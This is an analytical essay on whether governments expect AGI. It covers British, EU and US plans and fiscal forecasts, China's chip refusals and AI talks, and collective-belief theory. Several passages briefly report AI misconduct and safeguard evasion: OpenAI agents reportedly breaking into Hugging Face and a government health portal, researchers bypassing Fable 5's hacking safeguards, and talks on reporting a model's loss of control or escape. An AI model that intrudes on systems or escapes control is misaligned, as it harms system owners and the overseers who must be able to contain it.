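The British government asked an outsider, the technology investor Matt Clifford, to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan. He did not have to negotiate the wording with departments, and the government accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations in full and the rest in part. He argued that AI was improving extraordinarily fast and that Britain should be able to benefit if this continued. His most measurable proposal was to expand publicly funded computing power for research at least twentyfold by 2030. On safety, he mainly recommended continued support for the AI Security Institute. The government allocated about £2 billion to the plan in its June 2025 spending review, and a publicly funded AI supercomputer in Bristol began full operation that summer. By its own count, the government had completed about three-quarters of the actions within a year.

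The plan prepares Britain for a large economic opportunity, but the main public document from its risk planners, the National Risk Register, gives little sign that they are preparing for a large danger from AI. For each sudden emergency, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate how likely it is over the next few years and make a department responsible for it. In the 2023 register, they put the chance of a pandemic between 5% and 25% and rated its impact as catastrophic. They treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up slowly, so they gave it no probability. Their examples of its possible harms were more misinformation and a less competitive economy.

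The British government had considered dangerous AI, even though the register contained no worst case for it. In October 2023, two months after the register came out, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints its investors to systems so capable that nobody can evaluate them properly. The office gave none of the scenarios a probability either. But the government had not added dangerous AI to the process it uses to tell departments what to prepare for.

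### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission was more explicit about AGI than Washington or London. Its AI Continent Action Plan presented the next generation of models as a step towards AGI. The Commission's main response was to propose up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, for which it hoped to raise €20 billion from public and private sources. Companies and governments had sent 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but the formal competition slipped from the end of that year into 2026.

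To prepare workers, the Commission mainly planned to train more AI specialists and teach other people to use AI. It relied on the AI Act for safety. If officials expected AGI, they would probably have mentioned what the workers it replaced would do. The mention of AGI therefore looks more like an argument for buying chips than a forecast, though the Commission may have left the consequences for a later plan.

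### What the official forecasters assume

Economic forecasts have to be more precise than national strategies. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces the projections that Congress uses in its budget debates. According to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reported that CBO expects this to make the economy 1% larger in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

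CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that unemployment will fall back to its normal rate of 4.2% in 2032. It also projects that the share of adults who work or look for work will fall slightly, from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, which CBO attributes to changes in the make-up of the population. If CBO's economists expected AI to replace a large share of workers, one of these two projections would probably reflect it.

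Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), is slightly more optimistic about AI. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. That is almost a fifth of the total, since the OBR expects productivity growth to reach only 1.1% in 2031.

The OBR's evidence that AI has already affected productivity is mixed. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using some type of AI, twice the share of two years earlier. Output per worker has recently grown faster in information technology, but also in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less. Past productivity growth is also hard to measure precisely. In September British statisticians changed their method and raised their estimate of average hourly productivity growth between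 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%, a revision three times as large as the OBR's estimate of AI's effect.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff that does not represent the Fed's official view, also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appeared small so far. Outside government, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that AI will have raised GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The official figures are therefore in line with those of economists who use standard methods.

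Those methods usually treat AI as a technology that businesses adopt once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth while people were installing it, and after that output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. Explosive growth would require something different, such as AI that speeds up invention, including the invention of better AI.

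### Three per cent

White House officials have assumed that the economy will grow by 3% a year, while CBO projects 1.8%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), judged that AI productivity was a significant part of the administration's reasoning. Deregulation and tax cuts would be other parts of it.

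The administration has reasons to forecast high growth whether or not it believes in AI. Fast growth, along with tariffs and low interest rates, lets it project that the deficit will halve over ten years. Lawder and Cowan reported that productivity gains from AI were also central to its case for lower interest rates. But according to Dynan and colleagues, CBO's economists expect faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, so that case would be hard to sustain if the boom arrived.

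Even the White House, which has announced a new era of Super Intelligence, is planning for slower growth than during the internet boom. The American economy grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000.

### How far is this from explosive growth?

In a 2021 report for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Some argue that AI could cause it, because AI able to do nearly all work would act like extra workers. The economy could spend some of the extra output on more AI, which would produce still more output. Critics reply that tasks AI can't do, or can't do quickly, would hold back the rest of the economy.

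Ten years of compounding makes the gap between this and the official forecasts easier to see. An economy that grows by 1.8% a year is about 19.5% larger at the end of the decade (1.018¹⁰ ≈ 1.195).

| Assumption | Growth per year | Size in 2036, if 2026 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CBO's projection minus its AI effect | 1.7% | 118 |
| CBO's projection | 1.8% | 120 |
| White House assumption | 3% | 134 |
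| Rapid growth | 10% | 259 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 1,379 |

Before rounding, CBO's projection of the economy's size is about 1% larger than the same projection without AI, which matches CBO's own estimate of AI's effect. Explosive growth over the same decade would make the economy more than 11 times as large as CBO projects. A single year of it would add more output than CBO expects the economy to gain in the whole decade.

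Explosive growth would push output far above CBO's projection even if it started late in the ten-year period. If the economy followed CBO's path for seven years and then grew by 30% a year for three, output would reach about 249 in 2036 (2026 = 100), more than twice CBO's figure. Output would stay close to CBO's projection only if explosive growth began after 2036 or never.

### What a central forecast can hide

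Forecasters can reasonably object that their central projection is not meant to account for unlikely events. CBO (2026) says that it places its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Suppose a CBO economist sees a 90% chance that the economy will grow by 1.8% a year and a 10% chance that it will grow by 30% a year. The middle of her range is still 1.8%. Her probability-weighted average for the size of the economy in 2036 is about 2.45 times its 2026 size, but she would have no reason to publish that as her central case.

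CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so its forecast of a 0.1-point boost from AI shows only that it considers explosive growth less likely than not. If the forecast were an average of possible growth rates, it would imply at most about a 0.4% chance of 30% growth, even if the whole boost came from that chance.

The published ranges don't settle the matter either. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, including inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the rest is split evenly, there is about a one-in-six chance of growth above that range, so an economist who gave explosive growth a 15% chance could accept that estimate. The OBR bases its ranges on its past forecast errors and warns that they don't account for how uncertain the present is. Ranges made this way can't reflect an unprecedented danger or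 boom.

Parliament also requires the OBR to judge whether the government is likely to meet its budget target, which falls in the third year of the forecast, so the OBR has to give a precise figure. In the October 2026 forecast, the government meets its target by £15 billion. The OBR had earlier estimated that productivity growth 0.5 points higher could cut annual borrowing by about £50 billion by 2030–31. A chancellor who privately expected an AI boom would still have to plan taxes around the OBR's forecast, which does not assume one. The tax rises in the October Budget are therefore no evidence of what the chancellor thinks about AI.

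So a small central forecast is strong evidence that an office doesn't think explosive growth is likely, but it is nearly useless for telling whether the office sees a small chance of it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that CBO's economists think explosive growth by 2036 is more likely than not. If 5% of forecasting offices with that view would publish a boost of 0.1 points, and 60% of other offices would, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 3%. But an office that saw a 10% chance of explosive growth would publish much the same number as one that saw none.

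### Looking for the tail

The objection about cautious baselines doesn't apply to scenarios, which exist to explore what the baseline leaves out. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* includes scenarios for higher and lower energy prices, and earlier in 2026 the OBR modelled a rise in unemployment to about 7%. The OBR calls productivity a key risk and names AI as a possible source of faster growth, but it illustrates that risk with a change in productivity growth of 0.5 percentage points a year. An increase of that size would make the British economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

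CBO's scenarios for 2026 are narrower still. All four in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* would increase the deficit, by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years, compared with a projected total of $24.4 trillion. CBO has separately modelled faster productivity growth, also by 0.5 points. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (CBO, 2024) concluded that even the direction of AI's effect on revenue and spending was uncertain.

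The most detailed fiscal scenarios come from outside the government. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, one of whom used to run CBO, added AI effects to CBO's long-term projections. In their mildest scenario, productivity grows by an extra 0.5 points a year and all incomes rise in proportion. Federal debt after 30 years is then 39% of GDP lower than CBO projects, which removes about half of the projected increase. Most of the improvement comes from letting benefits and other spending grow more slowly than national income. The economists doubt that Congress would allow this, because it has historically kept much of the budget roughly stable relative to GDP.

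In their most extreme scenario, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year while AI permanently displaces many workers. Unemployment is 2 percentage points higher, the share of adults in the labour force is 4 points lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital among the richest fifth of the population. Even so, the economy would grow by only about 2.8% a year, less than the White House already assumes. They didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they thought it exceedingly difficult. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, even as it debated AI safety.

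One central bank publication does include extreme outcomes. In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible futures for American income per person. In the ordinary one, AI slightly raises growth for a decade. In another, income shoots upwards after a technological singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control or understanding. In a third, income drops to zero because humanity has died out. Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. Their short staff article had no effect on interest rates or budgets, but it shows that official economists can discuss such outcomes in public without damaging their institution's forecast.

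Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in the budget offices' scenarios. A few economists could add a case with 10% growth, or with a fifth of workers displaced, to the next outlook within weeks. The offices may have left it out because they consider it too unlikely, because nobody in the legislature has asked for it, or because they don't trust their models so far from past experience. The last reason would apply even to forecasters who were privately worried, since a tax model built on ordinary recessions is of little use for an economy in which most income comes from machines.

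## Is China preparing for AGI?

China has no independent budget office that publishes how much growth it expects from AI. The Politburo, the small group that leads the Communist Party, meets in private and releases a short summary. Officials can also give companies orders without publishing them. In January 2026 they told technology companies not to buy an American chip unless necessary, and gave no reason, as Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* reported. The published budget omits much of the money for AI because it comes from state banks, investment funds and local governments.

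Analysts therefore have to infer Beijing's expectations mainly from what it builds and buys. They also argue over single words in its documents.

### One term, two meanings

The argument centres on the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators render as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". 通用 is an everyday adjective for something that works in many settings, such as a part that fits several machines. The American term AGI implies at least human-level ability, but the Chinese term can refer to breadth alone, which a chatbot that translates, writes poems and fixes code already has.

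*Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, traces official interest in AGI from a mention in the 2017 national AI plan to a Politburo discussion in April 2023. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) is an essay that stages a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". According to the essay, the 2017 plan came with little money for anything as ambitious as AGI. The plan's main AI project spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects, and officials cared more about face recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation.

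The Politburo's summary of a 2023 meeting stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and told officials to guard against its risks. This was five months after ChatGPT's release, and the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and distinguished 通用人工智能 from specialised AI. It described 通用人工智能 as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was still at an early stage. Party newspapers often clarify brief announcements from the leadership in this way, so the article is better evidence of the intended meaning than a dictionary.

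The Believer replies that everybody in the field was talking about human-level AI in 2023, so the leaders must have discussed it. They may well have. The term's vagueness would also have been useful, since a researcher who hopes to build human-level machines and a ministry that wants better chatbots can both support it.

In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, used a less ambiguous term when he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to "strong AI" (强人工智能). He also called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But his laboratory depends on the state, so he had a reason to make AI sound important.

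The industry ministry's interpretation was much more modest. It listed 通用人工智能 in a funding round beside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the target for the projects was data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters about a hundred times larger.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published instructions for the "AI Plus" initiative (人工智能+), which aims to put AI into science, manufacturing, education, health care and government. Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, concluded that AGI was "now written into China's operating system for modernization", with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It argued that Beijing wants both control of general intelligence and wide use of AI, and expects each to help the other.

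At Davos in 2026, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said that China's "AI+" policy document does not mention AGI or chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy.

The milestones support Gong's reading. The State Council wants more than 70% take-up of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, followed by a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These targets measure use, and officials could meet all of them with slightly better versions of today's models. The absence of the term "AGI" is weaker evidence, because Trump's AI Action Plan doesn't mention it either.

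The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy until 2030, followed in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports. The plan makes "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) a target industry. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, summarises the plan as a bet on self-reliance and diffusion with a lot of hype. According to Sinolytics, the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, but it lists AGI theory as a topic for exploratory research. This keeps an option open with little commitment, and governments do it for many technologies they don't expect soon.

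Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI programmes. These pool computing power and data for large models, and some also cover brain-inspired AI and systems that reason about cause and effect. They mostly list applications in health care, city management, government services and self-driving cars. Local officials benefit from repeating the central government's language, especially when they need money, and MERICS notes that cash-strapped local governments are joining the AI Plus campaign. A local government may therefore announce an AGI programme mainly to get a data centre.

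### How much is China spending?

Chinese commitments look small compared with American ones, though they look large on their own. The figures below come from ChinaTalk, except the last, which is from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

| Commitment | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, from 2025 | $28 billion a year for five years | Loans, shares and insurance for the whole AI industry, including robotics and biomanufacturing |
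| Alibaba, from 2025 | $17.5 billion a year for three years | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Third round of the state's "Big Fund" | $47 billion in total | Chip manufacturing |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture | $100 billion a year intended | Computing power for advanced AI |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 plans | $650 billion | AI, mostly data centres |

Alibaba's planned yearly spending is less than 3% of what the four American companies announced for 2026. Even so, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its "ultimate goal" was AGI. The Bank of China's money is spread more widely than Stargate's, and state banks tend to lend to safe borrowers.

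But the American money is almost all private, so it shows what companies and their investors expect. The gap between the two governments is much smaller. China's $47 billion for chips is close to the roughly $53 billion that Congress provided in the CHIPS Act. Buchanan said that members could vote for that act without believing in AGI. The Skeptic makes a similar point about the Big Fund, since economic or military worries are enough to justify it.

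Where China puts its AI chips may be better evidence of whether it is preparing for AGI than how many it has. The total depends on China's wealth and on American export controls, but Beijing can decide where the chips go. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Instead, they were spread over many small data centres, and many stood idle. A government preparing for a sprint to AGI could have told its state-owned telecoms companies to pool them, but as of early 2025 Beijing had not done so.

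### The chips that Beijing turned away

In 2024, while Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, China's planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred the chip, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. After the United States banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them again in 2025, Beijing blocked most of them from about August.

By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the much more powerful H200 chips at around $27,000 each, roughly $54 billion in all. That month officials told customs agents not to let the chips in, and one person briefed on the directive called it "basically a ban for now". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported that officials had also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a set share of Chinese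 chips.

In May, Trump told reporters that China "chose not to" approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*). The first deliveries arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

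By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The Hong Kong estimate comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At January's price the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the latest quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the estimate is too high. The shortage on the mainland is less doubtful, since sellers there were asking about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s.

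### Would a government that expected AGI refuse them?

The argument from chip purchases is that if Chinese leaders expected AGI by 2029, computing power in 2026 would be worth almost any price to them. They would buy every H200 on offer, because Chinese factories can't yet make a chip that matches it for training large models. They turned most of the H200s away, so they must expect AGI later or not at all.

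This assumes that reaching AGI requires such chips. In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wondered whether Beijing had stopped believing that. He was attributing his own opinion to the Chinese government, though he called the idea a "maybe" and listed protectionism and smuggled chips among the other explanations. In July 2026, officials reportedly told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training models and should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Officials probably would not have reserved the H200s for training if they had thought, as Marcus suggested, that such chips could not lead to AGI.

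The most common reply to the argument is that Beijing wants to make its own chips. Rhodium, a research firm, describes a deep fear in Beijing of depending on its main rival for security. China also has a tactical reason to do so. Washington has offered better chips as Huawei's have improved, so progress at home brings further American concessions. But building a competitive chip industry is slow, and one that catches up in ten years is too late if AGI is three years away. A leader who gives up H200s to help Huawei is probably planning for a longer contest, so this reply partly supports the argument.

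Fear of a future American embargo is a weak reason for China to refuse chips and a good reason to stockpile them, because Washington can't take back chips that China already has. The exception is if the chips contain hidden controls. Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions a reported Chinese worry that they contain vulnerabilities. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. The worry could explain an early proposal to keep H200s away from the military, government agencies and state-owned companies. It is a much weaker explanation for why officials limited private internet companies to small numbers, since even a few compromised chips would be dangerous.

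Beijing may also have been bargaining. In January Reva Goujon of Rhodium thought it was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get". If so, we would expect Beijing to let the chips in after a deal. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, but most of the H200s were still in Hong Kong. Beijing may be holding out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer chips, though each summit without a deal makes this explanation a little less likely.

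Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. When the United States restricted this in November, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. That response may mean Beijing valued the rented computing power even while it was refusing the chips themselves. But Beijing objects to nearly every American control, so the response is weak evidence.

Together, the refusals are some evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI soon. If 15% of governments that expected AGI soon would have held back the chips for so long, compared with 50% of other governments, then a 30% estimate that Beijing expects AGI soon should fall to about 11%. Someone who takes the fear of hidden controls seriously might raise the 15% to 30%, which would lower the estimate only to about 20%. The refusal of the H20 adds little evidence, because both refusals probably follow from the same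 policy.

### A dialogue with two names

The most recent evidence is the different names the two governments use for their AI talks. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's wording (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman instead called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). China's name for them is 中美人工智能对话, or "China-US AI Dialogue", which a late-November opinion article in Caixin still used (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

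Beijing's choice of name is almost no evidence of how powerful it expects AI to become, since adopting the American name would have meant adopting Trump's brand. But because of that choice, word counts are still more informative for Chinese documents than for American ones, although 通用 is ambiguous between "general" and "general-purpose".

The agenda for the November China-US dialogue on AI is more informative. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described it in October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account wanted the two sides to define a "major risk" and agree how quickly each must report a "loss of control of a model" (模型失控) or a model's escape. On 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*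 (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account of the same meeting, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Xinhua sentence describes Xi speaking about security risks and human control in general and does not mention military decisions.

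Chinese officials can worry about losing control of AI without expecting AGI. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, so existing models already gave officials enough reason to worry. Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to talk about safety, since it wants the United Nations to have a larger role in governing AI and benefits from looking responsible.

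A working US-China channel for AI incidents would require more of both governments than talks do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A Chinese rule that required sharing embarrassing reports about DeepSeek with Washington would be much better evidence of concern than a summit statement. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two sides had set the next round of talks for 27 November, led by the Chinese vice premier and US treasury secretary who also run their trade talks.

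### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thinks the US-China race for dominance is largely an American story. In his 2025 paper on the race's rhetoric and reality, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that this story began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argued that there is no race if only one side is trying to win, and that the real race is between mostly American companies.

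He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI and found that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argued that no race was yet under way.

China's treatment of its own companies supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that it isn't racing. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators before releasing it to the public. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has also said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer in ChinaTalk's essay, which argues both sides, dismisses this as diplomacy. The statement alone is weak evidence, but the delay is stronger because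 it held back a Chinese company's product. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want Washington to cooperate with Beijing, which is easier to argue for if China isn't racing. But ChinaTalk also judged the Skeptic's case stronger, particularly on government policy.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagrees. Its report *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI as a goal that Chinese companies share with the national government, and treats DeepSeek's success as confirmation of a race. Another CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, calls human-level AI a key strategic goal of research in both China and the United States, and examines Chinese work on routes other than large language models. If CSET is right, modest clusters and refused chips are weak evidence that the Chinese government isn't pursuing AGI, because a government that bets on brain-inspired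 AI or on robots that learn from the physical world may not need a hundred thousand H200s.

This reply makes CSET's position hard to test, because large clusters would count as evidence of a race and small ones as evidence of a different route to AGI. To be persuasive, it needs signs that Beijing is spending heavily on the alternatives because it expects them to lead to AGI. The five-year plan's support for embodied AI might be such a sign, but a country with a huge manufacturing industry would want better robots anyway.

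Some of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories treat AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. AI that could do most human work would also satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI, though this goal sounds more modest than superintelligence.

The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mainly deny that Beijing expects AGI soon and is rushing to get it first, while CSET mainly argues that Beijing wants it. Most of what China has done fits a government that wants AGI, expects it in twenty years and is preparing by building chip factories, training engineers and spreading AI through its industries.

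This evidence would also fit a government that had secretly decided to hurry. CSET warns that Washington and its allies have no reliable way to track Chinese work on AI, which should lower confidence in every assessment, including CSET's own. Past errors have often been overestimates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a race may take dangerous risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

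ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to pool resources on a much larger scale while also changing the tone of their public statements. By August 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, whose value rested partly on the expectation that the state would underwrite it. This is a step towards pooling resources, but a small one compared with a national project. The clearest evidence would be a state-run cluster of several hundred thousand chips, which would need as much electricity as a city and would be difficult to hide from satellites.

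## Can a government be said to hold one belief about AI?

Phrases like "Beijing expects" and "Washington fears" treat a government as if it were one person. The Chinese officials who kept out the H200 chips may not be the ones who hope to build AGI. If people inside a government disagree, the government may have no single belief to infer, however good the evidence is.

### The missile sites in Cuba

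When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, its crews did little to hide the launch sites, and an American spy plane photographed them. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison suggested that the crews built the sites as they always had at home, where nobody had needed to camouflage them. An analyst who thinks of the Soviet government as one rational actor would instead look for a motive, and might conclude that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles.

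Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis with three models. In the rational actor model, a government picks the best means to its ends, so we can infer what it wants and expects from its acts. In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations, and an act may reflect only their routines. In the government politics model, officials with different jobs and information bargain, and the outcome may be something none of them wanted at the start.

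CAISI's flat budget has a different explanation under each model. Officials may have judged that $10 million was enough, copied the previous year's figure, or settled on it after an argument about something else.

### Votes that go in circles

In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar argument about legislatures. He objected to courts interpreting a law by asking what Congress intended, because its hundreds of members have their own intentions and majority voting can't reliably combine them into one.

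Suppose three legislators have to choose between a strong AI law, a weak one and none.

| Legislator | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Strong law | Weak law | No law |
| Cautious | Weak law | No law | Strong law |
| Sceptical | No law | Strong law | Weak law |

The sceptic likes the weak law least because she thinks it would cost money and protect nobody. Two of the three prefer the strong law to the weak one, two prefer the weak law to none, and two prefer no law to the strong one, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If they first choose between the strong law and no law, no law wins and then loses to the weak law. If they first choose between the strong law and the weak one, the strong law wins and then loses to no law. Whoever sets the order can get a weak law or no law without changing anyone's mind, so an outsider would be wrong to read either result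 as Congress's view of AI.

### Three officials

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a related problem, which arises when a group votes on the reasons for a decision as well as on the decision itself. Suppose three officials agree that the government should act now if and only if AGI is likely within five years and acting now would help.

| Official | Is AGI likely within five years? | Would acting now help? | Should we act now? |
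|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each official's are consistent. An outsider who surveyed the officials would report that the government expects AGI soon, while one who saw only its inaction might conclude that it does not expect AGI soon.

This need not be rare. Suppose each official has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, independently of everything else. A majority of three then accepts each premise about 42% of the time, and in 30% of those cases a majority still votes against acting. The problem gets worse in larger groups. In a legislature of several hundred, a large majority would almost certainly accept each premise, but only about 36% of members would accept both, so the legislature would almost always vote against acting.

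List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's opinions on connected questions like these can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows every consistent set of individual opinions, gives each person equal weight and treats every question the same way.

### Eighteen days in June

American policy on Anthropic's most powerful models is a good test case because the government seemed to change its mind several times in June 2026.

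In April Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into working attacks, so that they could repair their systems. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the scheme covered, with the help of classified tests of their hacking abilities.

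The order stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order's opening credited America's lead in AI to the refusal to stifle companies with burdensome regulation.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

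The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Soon after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards removed. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the licence requirement the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

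Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. On 26 June he wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The same day OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners approved by Washington (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said the limit was short-term and that the government had requested it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

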